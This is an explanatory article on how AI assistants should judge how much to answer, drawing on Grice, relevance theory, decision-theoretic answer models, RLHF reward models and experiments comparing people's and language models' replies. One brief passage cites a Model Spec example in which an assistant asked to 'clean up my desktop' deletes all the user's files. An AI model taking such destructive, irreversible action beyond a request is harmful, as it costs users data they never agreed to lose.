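# How much to answer: inferring what an asker wants and training AI assistants to give proportionate answers

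## The problem and the terms needed to state it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. People usually tell an assistant what they want to know but seldom say how much they want to know about it. The assistant has to infer the amount, and it can give too much or too little. Research on this problem comes from the philosophy of language, psychology experiments on questions and answers, studies of people using search engines and chatbots, and engineering work on the training methods that shape an assistant's behavior.

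Suppose three people type the question "How do I back up my phone?" One is in a boarding queue at an airport. Another is at home and has never backed up anything. The third manages an office and is writing a policy for the staff's phones.

The traveller wants to know what to tap. On an iPhone, the steps are Settings, the owner's name, iCloud, iCloud Backup and Back Up Now. The one condition worth passing on from Apple's *How to back up your iPhone or iPad with iCloud* is that the phone has to stay on Wi-Fi until the backup finishes. On Android, the steps in Google's *Back up your data* are Settings, Google, All services, Backup and Back up now, and Google warns that the backup can take up to 24 hours. For someone about to lose the airport's Wi-Fi, that warning is probably the most useful fact after the steps themselves.

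The same taps would give the novice one backup, made today. The novice presumably wants to still have the photos next year, and that requires automatic backup. Apple says an iPhone backs up automatically when the setting is on, the phone has power and Wi-Fi, and the screen is locked. The novice also has to choose where to back up. *How to Back up an iPhone*, a help page from Grand Valley State University (GVSU) in Michigan, describes two options: iCloud, which includes 5 GB of free storage, and a computer, which costs nothing. The page also mentions a temporary 21-day iCloud backup for people who are switching phones, which is accurate and on topic but of no use to someone who is keeping their phone.

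For the office manager, the tap-by-tap instructions may be wrong. Google's backup does not work on a company-owned device, or on a personal one with a work profile, according to Google's *Back up or restore data on your Android device*. The manager needs to settle who owns the phones, which data matters, where the copies go and who may restore them. Managing phones across an organisation is a large enough subject to fill a US National Institute of Standards and Technology publication, *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise* (Howell, Franklin and colleagues, 2023).

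The same words call for different answers here, first because the *scope of the request* differs. Scope is the range of content or work that the asker wants covered, whether or not the words state it. The question is also an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out something the assistant needs to know to answer well. It doesn't even give the make of phone. A *proportionate answer* fits the asker's need, so that adding or removing material would serve the asker worse. An earlier form of this idea appears in the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. *Over-answering* means including material that burdens the asker more than it helps. *Under-answering* means leaving out material that would help the asker more than it would burden them.

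### Scope, detail and length

An answer's scope (how much ground it covers), detail (how finely it treats that ground) and length (how many words it takes) are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training assistants, prints two answers to "How can I improve my sleep quality?" that help distinguish them. The short answer is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one has headings and lists. It advises against caffeine after lunch rather than "late in the day", which adds detail on the same point. It also suggests seeing a clinician if the trouble persists, which widens the scope. Its opening joke, about making the bedroom so boring that the brain gives up, adds almost nothing but length.

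Length is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative. Here are two answers for the traveller, each of exactly thirty words:

> Open Settings, tap your name, then iCloud, then iCloud Backup, then Back Up Now. Stay on Wi-Fi until it finishes. If boarding starts first, run it again when you land.

> iCloud is Apple's online storage. Every account includes 5 GB free, and you can buy more. You can also back up to a computer for free, and either option works well.

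The first reply is proportionate, assuming the phone is an iPhone. The second both over-answers and under-answers, because it explains storage plans to someone who needs to press a button and never mentions the button. It would be much better for the novice, as the opening of a longer reply.

A long answer can also be proportionate. If the office manager asks for a draft policy, thirty words would be useless, and the manager may not want to cut anything from two pages on ownership, permitted storage, restoring data and staff who leave.

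### The clues an assistant has

The first clue to what an asker wants is the wording of the request. "My phone" and "our phones" point to different scopes, as do "quickly" and "step by step". The asker's vocabulary also shows some of what they already know. Sometimes people ask no question and just paste in an error message, hoping for an explanation, or code with its failed tests, hoping for a fix. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes both cases.

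The form of a question only partly indicates how much to answer. "What is the capital of France?" and "How many piano tuners are there in Chicago?" each ask for a single fact. Under that edition of the Spec, a sentence that only names Paris is a correct answer, but an estimate of about 100 piano tuners is a violation if it comes without an explanation. The reason seems to be that readers can't judge an estimate without seeing the assumptions behind it.

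Earlier turns of the conversation can settle what the question leaves open. Someone who asked about gate changes five minutes ago is probably travelling. This clue is not always reliable, because a long conversation can exceed what the model can process. ChatGPT then drops part of the history, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what the model still has. A stated purpose ("I'm writing a policy for our staff") is the best clue, and the one askers most often leave out.

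How much to answer also depends on the setting, including the device. A phone screen has less room for a reply than a document editor, and an assistant built into the phone's software might already have the make and model. Some output goes only to another program, which needs a precise format. An assistant that receives a request through a developer's application may be unable to tell whether a person is at the other end.

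The developer (the company or person who builds a product on the model) can also fix the scope in advance with instructions that the user never sees. In one example from the Spec, the model is a maths tutor whose developer has asked for hints and no full solutions. A pupil then demands the whole solution, step by step, and the Spec counts giving it as a violation.

When an assistant can't infer what a user wants from the available clues, it needs a default. OpenAI's 2025 default was to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial clarifying questions. That works well for most people who ask about phone backups but badly for the office manager. The company published an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It adds a subsection on carefully considering context, including conversations, memories and other evidence of what people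 intend, and removes much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason that more capable models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions.

### How training shapes the amount

A written default has no effect until a model is trained to follow it, and training starts from a *base model*, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain and plant breeders' rights. Developers change this by training the model on many questions paired with good answers. The model is still trained to predict the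 next piece of text, but only the answers count towards the training signal, so it learns to produce answers and to stop. It presumably also learns how long an answer usually is. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that has been through this stage and later ones, completes the same sentence with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, which were not requested but add little length.

Examples show a model what an answer looks like, and the next stage adjusts it towards answers that people like better. Developers collect *preference data*: records of which of two answers a person or model judged better. They use these records to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with its final layer altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer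 A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training raises the scores of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as they can. The assistant then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant to make preferred answers more probable and disfavoured ones less probable (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

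Two features of this arrangement matter for proportion. First, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only the better of the two shown and may not even be correct. If both answers run to a page, the data will record which one was preferred but won't include the three-line reply that might have beaten both. Second, the reward model scores an answer based only on its text and the prompt. The traveller, the novice and the office manager typed the same words, so unless something else in the prompt distinguishes them, a given answer gets the same score for all three. The person comparing the answers may not be any of them, and researchers have not settled whether the person who wrote a prompt should also compare the answers.

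Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades or compares answers. To compare two answers, the judge receives them with the question and written instructions, then picks one or declares a tie. Developers use these verdicts to rank finished assistants and as preference data for training new ones. One widely copied set of instructions, which Lambert reprints, tells the judge to consider depth and level of detail among other qualities, and a few lines later tells it not to let length influence the decision. These instructions are hard to reconcile, since depth and detail nearly always take words. *Length bias*, the tendency of a judge or reward model to favour answers for their length rather than their content, is a well-known hazard of using model judges.

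A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that gives the judge a firmer basis for grading an answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes how school examinations use a marking scheme that records what a good answer contains and how many points each part is worth. Lambert prints a ten-item rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Giving exactly five is a "hard rule", while avoiding unnecessary detail is a "principle", a different level of priority. He also reprints a prompt that has a model write rubrics for science questions. Under that prompt, omitting an essential fact invalidates the answer, whereas conciseness is an optional item, to include if brevity is valued. Anyone who trains on such rubrics penalises under-answering far more than over-answering, perhaps without meaning to.

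### What each error costs

Whether that tradeoff is right depends on how the errors affect the asker. Surplus material takes time to read, and OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists generating text among an assistant's side effects, alongside sending emails and deleting files, because it may use up the user's time and money. Surplus material can also bury what the asker needs, which is often the greater loss. If the warning about 24 hours is the ninth of twelve bullet points, the traveller may not read it before the flight.

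An answer that is too short leaves the asker without a fact they need, or makes them ask again to get it. Asking again is easy when the asker can tell that something is missing, as a traveller with an Android phone can when given iPhone steps. But a novice who is given only the taps for a single manual backup won't notice the gap, and may find out that automatic backup needs power, Wi-Fi and a locked screen only after the phone is gone. Because askers tend to notice when an answer includes too much but often can't tell when it includes too little, there is a decent reason to lean towards inclusion when the asker is new to a subject, though not to include everything.

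Doing more than the user wanted can cause more harm when the assistant acts as well as writes, because extra work may be impossible to undo, while a reader can skip an extra paragraph. In one example from the Spec, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant misunderstands and deletes all the files.

Describing the asker's *decision problem* helps in judging whether a fact belongs in the answer. The decision problem consists of the available actions, how good each would be, and what the asker does not yet know. The traveller can start a backup at the gate, wait until the hotel, or fly without one, but does not know how long a backup takes. The answer should include the duration because it could change the traveller's choice, while an explanation of what iCloud is would be very unlikely to.

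An assistant that cannot tell which problem it faces has two fallbacks besides asking. One is the *minimal sufficient answer*, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical asker. For the phone question, that might be the path for each make of phone plus the point about Wi-Fi. This answer can be disproportionate when the actual asker isn't typical. The other is a *staged answer*, which starts with a short answer and then either gives more detail or offers it. A staged answer with the taps at the top and automatic backup underneath could serve both the traveller and the novice, but it would mislead the office manager unless the opening lines included a warning that work phones follow different rules.

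## What theories of conversation say an answer should contain

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how much a speaker should say. In his 1967 Harvard lectures, partly published in 1975 as "Logic and Conversation", he described conversation as a joint activity whose participants more or less share a purpose. Under his *cooperative principle*, each participant should contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the conversation. He grouped his more specific rules, or maxims, into four categories: quantity (how much to say), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear).

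Grice's maxim of quantity sets a minimum and a maximum for how much information a speaker should give. *logic and conversation* (2020), a blogger's reading notes on Grice's essay, gives both parts: a speaker should supply all the information that the conversation calls for at that point, but should not be "more informative than is required". Grice compared this to helping someone mend a car, where a mechanic who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. He put brevity under manner instead, along with clarity and order, so a rambling answer can still contain exactly the right information.

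His example of saying too little has two people planning a holiday in France. One would like to visit a friend, if it isn't far out of the way, and asks where the friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is too vague for planning a route, so the asker, assuming the reply was meant to help, concludes that the other person doesn't know which town. If the other person did know and was only being brief, the asker now believes something false. An assistant that gives a vague answer to be brief runs the same risk, since the user may assume it can't be more specific.

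Grice was less sure about the rule against saying too much. He wrote that someone might object that saying too much wastes time but isn't a failure to cooperate. He answered that the extra information can confuse listeners by raising side issues, and can mislead them because they assume it has a point. Suppose a guest asks whether a hotel is near the station and hears, "Yes, five minutes' walk, and the street is safe at night." Even if the answer is true, it makes the guest start wondering about safety.

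Grice also had another doubt, which is harder to dismiss. If surplus information is irrelevant, "be relevant" already forbids it and the ceiling is redundant. This holds if "relevant" means useful to this listener now. If it only means on topic, speakers still need the ceiling to exclude details like the 21-day iCloud backup, which is on topic for the novice but useless. Grice stated the maxim of relation only as "be relevant" and admitted that these two words hid problems he had not solved.

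### Effect against effort

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson built a theory on those two words in *Relevance* (1986). In their theory, a remark has *cognitive effects* when it changes what the listener believes, by supporting a belief, overturning one, or combining with one to yield a new conclusion. Understanding the remark also takes *processing effort*. A remark is more relevant the more effect it has and the less effort it takes.

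In one of their examples, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her dinner host to ask what is on the menu. If the host says "We are serving meat," she learns that she probably won't enjoy the meal. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant because she also learns that she can't eat it. The host could also say, "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46." Since 7² − 3 is 46, Mary can work out that dinner is chicken, but the reply is less relevant than "We are serving chicken" because she has to do arithmetic to understand it.

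Sperber and Wilson replace Grice's floor and ceiling with a single balance between what a listener gains from a remark and the effort of understanding it. They hold that a listener may presume the remark is worth that effort, which explains how surplus information misleads. Someone who has to process more expects to gain more and looks for it, as the hotel guest did. Word count is a poor guide to effort on this theory, because a long plain sentence can be easier to follow than a short dense one.

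A weakness of this theory is that neither effect nor effort has a unit of measurement. Sperber and Wilson instead compare replies, which is easy when two replies have the same effects, as the plain and arithmetical versions of the "chicken" reply do. Judging whether a slightly helpful second paragraph is worth thirty seconds of reading is much harder.

### When one example is enough

Linguists have worked on the narrower problem of when an answer settles, or *resolves*, a question. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof took a strict view in 1984. On their account, a speaker resolves "Who is sick?" only by naming everyone who is sick and conveying that nobody else is. Such a *full-list answer* suits someone who asks "Who was at the meeting?" to write the minutes, but someone who asks "Where can I buy a newspaper?" needs only one shop. Linguists call an answer that names just one or a few cases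 a mention-some answer, but the plainer term used here is *one-example answer*.

The words of the question don't reliably show which kind the asker needs. Someone who missed the meeting and wants to know what it decided may also ask who was there, and for that purpose one name will do, provided it belongs to somebody willing to talk. How finely to answer varies too. In a case that van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, takes from earlier linguists, Jill is about to step off a plane, and the flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. "Helsinki" shows that she does. If she is stepping out of a taxi in Helsinki and gives the driver the same answer, the driver has reason to worry. (Van Rooy later spelled his name van Rooij.)

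"Why" questions usually have no obvious list to complete, and a sufficient answer depends largely on what the asker already knows. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, imagine Bob asking his friend Alice why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome!" is enough if Bob can infer that Rome was sunny and that she spent time outdoors. If he already knew about the trip, or knows that it rained in Rome all week, the answer leaves him as puzzled as before.

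Van Rooy proposed that the asker's decision problem settles how many cases to name and how finely to describe them. He puts numbers on the problem: the asker's probability $P(w)$ for each possible state of the world $w$, and the utility $U(a,w)$ of taking action $a$ in that state. The expected utility of an action is its average over the states, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

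An answer $C$ changes the probabilities and may change which action is best. Van Rooy gives two measures of what it is worth. The *value of sample information*, from statistical decision theory, takes the asker's best action after hearing $C$ and compares it with $a_0$, the action she would have taken otherwise, judging both in the light of $C$. The *utility value* compares her prospects after hearing $C$ with her prospects before:

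$$VSI(C) = \max_a EU(a,C) - EU(a_0,C)$$

$$UV(C) = \max_a EU(a,C) - \max_a EU(a)$$

An example from his paper, with three equally likely states and three actions, shows how much these can differ. The table gives the utility of each action in each state.

| | State u | State v | State w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 7 | 4 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

With no further information, the asker takes action 2, which averages 3. If she learns that the state is v or w, she stays with action 2, which now averages 5.5. This reassures her without changing what she does, so the value of sample information is 0 and the utility value is 2.5. If she instead learns that the state is u or w, action 2 averages only 1, and she switches to action 1, which averages 2.5. The value of sample information is then 1.5, but the utility value is −0.5 because her best option is worse than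 she had thought.

Many useful warnings are like that. Van Rooy points out that the two measures always agree on the average worth of a question, so either can be used to decide what to ask. The choice of measure does matter when deciding what to put in an answer, and the value of sample information looks like the better guide, because a measure that gives bad news a lower score would lead the answerer to cut warnings first.

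For van Rooy, an answer resolves the asker's decision problem when one action is at least as good as every other in all the states that the answer leaves open. In his main example, a person wants an Italian newspaper and can walk either to the station or to the palace, and one or both places may sell it. "At the station, at least" resolves her problem, although she still knows nothing about the palace. "Only at the station" is more informative but no more useful to her, so van Rooy ranks it lower, following Groenendijk and Stokhof's idea that extra information takes effort to process. When every name could affect what the asker does, as it could for the person writing the minutes, the same rule yields the full list. When one example is enough, it still has to suit the asker's purpose. A person who asks where to buy Stephen King's books wants a shop nearby, and van Rooy objects to theories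 that would accept any shop as an answer.

Van Rooy also argues that a question's meaning is incomplete without the decision problem behind it. Part of his evidence is that "John knows where he can buy an Italian newspaper" is true if John knows of one relevant place. If van Rooy is right, an assistant can't rely on "just answering the question", because the words alone don't determine whether to name one shop or all of them.

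However, this ranking uses effort only to break ties. If an extra fact improves the asker's choice at all, the fuller answer ranks higher, no matter how long it is. To weigh a small benefit against a small burden, a theory has to include a penalty for saying more.

### A model of the respondent

*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) develops a probabilistic model that includes such a penalty. (A polar question asks for yes or no.) The standard example comes from *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023). A café has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A bare "no" is true and complete, but people most often add that there is iced coffee. The model predicts this addition from what the respondent can infer about the customer. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic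 Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) gives the model's formulas.

The reasoning starts from an imaginary *literal respondent*, $R_0$, who ignores the wider context. Given a question $q$ and a state of the world $w$, this respondent picks at random among the replies that are true and "safe", which for the café means only "yes" or "no". If $T(w,q)$ is the set of those replies and $|T(w,q)|$ is how many it contains, each reply $r$ in the set has the probability

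$$R_0(r \mid w,q) = \frac{1}{|T(w,q)|}$$

and every other reply has probability zero.

Next comes an *asker* who has a decision problem $\mathcal{D}$ and expects replies of that literal kind. The value of the problem, $V(\mathcal{D})$, is the utility she can expect from choosing an option on her present beliefs. Here $\pi_Q$ stands for those beliefs, and $\aleph$ for her way of choosing, which favours options with higher expected utility:

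$$V(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \aleph}\big[\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi_Q}[U(w,a)]\big]$$

She prefers questions whose likely replies would raise that value, after subtracting the cost $C$ of producing the question and the reply. $\mathcal{D}^{r,q}$ is her problem as it stands once she has heard reply $r$ to question $q$:

$$Q(q \mid \mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{SM}_{\alpha_Q}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi_Q}\big[\mathbb{E}_{r \sim R_0}[V(\mathcal{D}^{r,q}) - C(r)]\big] - C(q)\Big)$$

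SM stands for *soft-max*, a rule that turns scores into probabilities so that better options are more likely but not certain. An option with score $x$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha x}$, and a larger $\alpha$ shifts more of the probability to the best option. With two options and $\alpha = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models.

The *pragmatic respondent*, $R_1$, then reasons backwards from the question to the problem behind it, using Bayes' rule. A decision problem becomes more probable if it was common to begin with and if people who have it tend to ask this question:

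$$\pi(\mathcal{D} \mid q) \propto Q(q \mid \mathcal{D})\,\pi(\mathcal{D})$$

For example, suppose that out of 210 customers, 100 want something cold with caffeine, 100 want something cold and sweet, and ten want only iced tea. If 60 of the first group, 30 of the second and all ten of the third would ask for iced tea, a barista who hears the question should give the three goals probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

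Finally, the respondent picks a reply by its expected worth across those goals, less its cost:

$$R_1(r \mid q) = \mathrm{SM}_{\alpha_R}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\big[(1-\beta)\big(-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_Q^{r,q} \,\|\, \pi_{R_1})\big) + \beta V(\mathcal{D}^{r,q}) - C(r)\big]\Big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the asker's beliefs after the reply differ from the respondent's, and is zero when they match. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between informing the asker and helping her choose. At $\beta = 0$ the respondent cares only about passing on what they know, and at $\beta = 1$ only about the asker's decision.

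### How many drinks to name

Take $\beta = 1$ and keep the barista's probabilities. Say that iced coffee is worth 0.8 to a customer who wants caffeine, 0.3 to one who wants something sweet, and 0 to one who wants only iced tea. Soda is worth 0.3, 0.8 and 0 to the same customers, and Chardonnay is worth nothing to any of them. Naming coffee alone is worth

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.57$$

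If the barista names coffee and soda, each customer can take whichever suits them better, which gives $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Adding Chardonnay leaves the figure at 0.72, so the choice between the two answers depends on the penalty for naming each item.

| Added after "no" | Worth | Net at 0.1 per item | Net at 0.2 per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
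| Coffee and soda | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The barista should name both coffee and soda if the penalty for naming another drink is 0.1, but only coffee if it is 0.2. The better reply changes at 0.15, which is the expected benefit of adding soda. Soda helps only the customer who wants something sweet, by 0.5, so at a penalty of 0.1 it is worth mentioning only if the probability of that goal is above 0.2. If the customer had come in yawning and the barista put that probability at 0.1, naming only coffee would be better. A respondent who knows less about the asker has reason to say more, which is one reasonable explanation for long answers from an assistant that can't see who is typing.

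Because the model uses a soft-max, it predicts a spread of replies. With $\alpha$ set to 10 (an arbitrary choice) and a cost of 0.1, a respondent choosing among all eight combinations would name coffee and soda about 42% of the time, coffee alone 25% and all three 15%.

Linglib, a software library that re-codes models from linguistics, includes a simplified café example whose drink values come from people's ratings. On a ten-point scale, naming coffee is worth 5.56 and naming all three drinks is worth 7.13. The model subtracts about one point for each drink named, so naming only coffee scores higher, at about 4.6 against 4.1. Offering only soda is worth 4.24, or about 3.2 after the subtraction, which is slightly less than the 3.4 for a bare "no", so in this model a mediocre suggestion is worse than none.

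An open question such as "What drinks do you have?" yields an even simpler rule. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, give the customer one of two goals. A reply that serves only the likelier goal is worth 1 if that guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a full list always serves but loses a fixed amount for its length. The full list is therefore better whenever that loss is smaller than the chance of guessing wrong. (The bartender can also ask which kind of drink the customer wants.)

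### What the theory takes for granted

These calculations are easy because somebody specified the goals, values and costs beforehand. For the café, the researchers listed the possible questions, replies and goals themselves, and got the values by asking 453 people how happy someone who wanted one thing would be with another. A language model can now supply those ratings. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's. Listing the goals seems harder. When 35 people suggested what an asker might want, they included goals such as getting the item for a friend, which the model was less likely to suggest. Most questions are also more open-ended than one asked in a café with three drinks.

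The balance between informing and helping also varies. Linglib reports a fitted $\beta$ of 0.96 for the iced-tea questions and 0.29 for a set of scenes that put the same question in different contexts. So the model can describe how people answered, but it doesn't predict how much weight plain information should get in a new situation. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* notes more broadly that it is unclear which notion of utility best explains how people communicate.

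In the model, the cost term $C(r)$ is the effort of producing a reply. A busy barista keeps answers short to save effort, and the customer benefits. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that such costs may have no clear counterpart in a language model. An assistant can produce ten more items with almost no effort, so if it uses this formula, $C(r)$ has to represent the reader's time and attention, which the assistant can't observe.

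The model also leaves out Grice's worry about misleading people. Its asker updates her beliefs as if a literal respondent had answered, and concludes nothing from what the actual respondent chose to mention. Real readers do draw such conclusions, and may think there is only one shop if an answer names only one, so "for example" or "at least" can be worth the extra words.

The assumption that matters most for an AI assistant is that askers know what to ask for. Inferring a decision problem from a question works only if people choose questions that suit their problems. The novice who asks how to back up a phone may never have heard of automatic backup. In van Rooy's terms, it isn't among her actions, so an answer about it has no value. The problem is worse if she has given a possibility zero probability, such as the backup leaving out her photos. Updating on it would mean dividing by zero,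 so the formula cannot assign a value to telling her about it, even though it may be what she most needs to know.

The case for volunteering information is that the respondent can use their own knowledge to judge what the asker would do if she knew it too, and how much better that would be than what she is about to do. Someone who asks which gate the Lisbon flight leaves from would want to hear that the airline has cancelled it. People consult doctors and lawyers partly because they don't know which questions to ask, so an expert who answered only the questions asked would serve them poorly.

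An assistant should volunteer information the asker might not know only if it is worth the time it takes to read. Suppose a warning saves two hours for one asker in fifty. That averages 144 seconds saved per reader for perhaps five seconds of reading, so the assistant should include it. A tip that saves one minute for one asker in fifty averages only 1.2 seconds saved for the same five seconds of reading, so the assistant should leave it out.

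But it isn't enough for each addition to pass this test on its own. Twenty warnings that take five seconds each take a minute and forty seconds to read, and a reader who gives up after the fifth misses the rest. Each addition therefore also has to be worth more than whatever it pushes down the page. A reader who finishes will assume, as Grice said, that each warning is there for a reason, so a remote danger mentioned without its odds can sound likely.

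## Experiments on how people and models answer questions

If a good answer depends on why the asker wants to know, people should answer the same question differently when the reason changes. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, tested this on merchants who thought the experimenter was a customer. According to the blog post *Clark* (2012), the method was to choose a question, phone a dozen shops from the directory and write down each reply word for word.

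Some of the calls were about closing times. "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" is literally a question about whether the merchant is able to say. According to Clark, listeners sometimes take that question seriously and answer it along with the implied question about the closing time ("Yes, we close at six"), and sometimes treat it as a formality and give only the time ("Six"). Merchants often answered both questions.

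The calls about prices bear more directly on how much to say. Callers asked liquor shops whether a bottle of Jim Beam bourbon cost more than five dollars. Merchants tended to give the price to callers who had first said they wanted to buy some bourbon, and more often gave just a "yes" or "no" to those who had first said they had five dollars to spend. Someone with exactly five dollars can decide from a yes or no, so the price adds nothing. Van Rooy's rule, published 24 years later, predicts this pattern.

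In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling the Time* (2002), Jean-Baptiste van der Henst, Laure Carles and Dan Sperber asked passers-by for the time and noted who rounded it to a multiple of five minutes. Among people with analogue watches, 97% rounded, which may have been to save effort, because a dial is easier to read roughly than exactly. On a digital watch the exact time is the easier answer, but 57% of the people wearing one still rounded. They seem to have done a little extra work to give the stranger a simpler answer.

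People also rounded less when the exact time mattered. If the stranger mentioned that his own watch wasn't working properly, 49% of people with analogue watches rounded, compared with 94% of those who heard the plain question. If he mentioned an appointment, 97% rounded when it was more than 15 minutes away and 75% when it was closer.

Raymond Gibbs and Gregory Bryant ran four more experiments of this kind for *Striving for Optimal Relevance When Answering Questions* (2008), and also recorded the pauses, "um"s and other words that people said along with the time. They argue that these help the listener too, since "it's, um, almost three" makes clear that the time is approximate. Adding them takes little effort and can prevent the kind of misunderstanding in Grice's South of France example.

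### The iced-tea experiments

The café question from the previous section comes from two experiments that Tsvilodub and colleagues published in 2023. In the first, 158 native English speakers read short scenes and typed a reply to the person asking. Each participant saw four of the 30 scenes. Every scene listed three available options, none of which was the thing requested. One was the best substitute (iced coffee), one was similar but less useful (soda), and one was unrelated (Chardonnay). The scenes came in pairs with the roles swapped, so that iced coffee was the best substitute in one and the unrelated option in the other. This helped the researchers distinguish a sense of relevance from a habit of mentioning common drinks.

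Of the replies, 52% offered only the best substitute, 20% gave a bare "no", 18% offered the similar option, with or without the best substitute, and 10% listed everything. Almost nobody offered only the unrelated option. In terms of the barista example, these participants answered more like people who are fairly reluctant to mention an extra item.

The second experiment tested whether people simply offer whatever most resembles the thing requested. It put the same question and the same options into two different situations. Suppose a friend asks for a blanket. If she is cold on your sofa, a thick coat would do. If she has to move a mirror, bubble wrap would do, though it isn't much like a blanket. There were 12 such pairs and 119 participants, each of whom saw only one version of a scene. What they offered changed with the situation, so resemblance alone doesn't explain their answers.

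The researchers also gave the scenes to language models. The table compares people's replies in the second experiment with those of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, under four kinds of prompt. One kind contained only the scene. The other three added one worked case before the scene, with reasoning about what the asker needed, an example answer, or both.

| What the reply offered | People | GPT-3, scene alone | With reasoning | With an answer | With both |
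|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best substitute for the situation | 33% | 6% | 28% | 54% | 45% |
| Option most like the request | 10% | 9% | 4% | 18% | 14% |
| Other relevant options, or a mix | 33% | 31% | 21% | 15% | 22% |
| Unrelated option | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% | 5% |
| Everything | 3% | 42% | 39% | 0% | 9% |
| Nothing | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Something else | 13% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

Without a worked example, GPT-3 listed everything 42% of the time, compared with 3% for people. Showing it one example answer eliminated this problem, while a paragraph of reasoning without an answer barely helped. ChatGPT behaved much like GPT-3 in the first experiment. Some older models from the BERT family, which answer by copying part of the text they were given, offered the best substitutes nearly as often as people did in the first experiment, but not in the second. No model matched the full spread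 of human replies in either experiment.

Tsvilodub and colleagues describe GPT-3 as outperforming people when it had an example answer to follow, because it picked the best substitute more often. That description is generous, since GPT-3 also offered the unrelated option 8% of the time, which people never did. The researchers also always listed the best substitute first, so a model that copied the first item would have scored well.

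These model results describe systems from early 2023, many generations behind the assistants of late 2026. They also varied by version. The GPT-3 release in the table never gave a bare "no", while the release before it did so in up to half of its replies, depending on the prompt.

The human results have held up better, but participants had to type every word because the researchers had disabled copying from the scene. The researchers point out that people may have listed fewer options partly to save themselves effort. The digital watch results are some evidence that people also shorten answers for the listener's sake, but neither experiment distinguishes between the two motives when people list drinks.

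### A language model inside the probabilistic model

Two years later Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the probabilistic model of the respondent to the same 30 scenes. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to supply some or all of the goals, replies and values that researchers had previously specified, but still used the probabilistic model's formulas for the inference.

They scored each version by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its mix of replies and people's, which is zero when the two mixes are identical. A version that ignores the scene and gives every type of reply an equal share scores 0.154. Most of the hybrids did clearly better than that, and about as well as the handmade model. A language model answering directly did worse. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, scored 0.28 with no example to follow, which is worse than the version that ignores the scene, and 0.15 with one example.

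One of the researchers' own comparisons casts some doubt on whether the hybrids succeed because they reason about what the asker wants. When the researchers removed the goal from the step that judges how likely somebody is to ask a given question, the fit got only slightly worse with GPT-4o-mini and improved with Qwen. The full hybrid also had no penalty for longer replies, so its good fit doesn't explain why people keep their replies short.

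Two small studies in the same paper asked people about goals directly. In one, 50 participants read a reply like "no, but we have iced coffee" and explained why it was reasonable. They mentioned what the asker wanted or intended in 43% of the explanations, mentioned a feature that mattered for that purpose, such as being cold and non-alcoholic, in another 20%, and appealed to general similarity in 21%. The researchers call this mild support for their model. That seems right, because people asked to justify a reply may give reasons that played no part in producing it.

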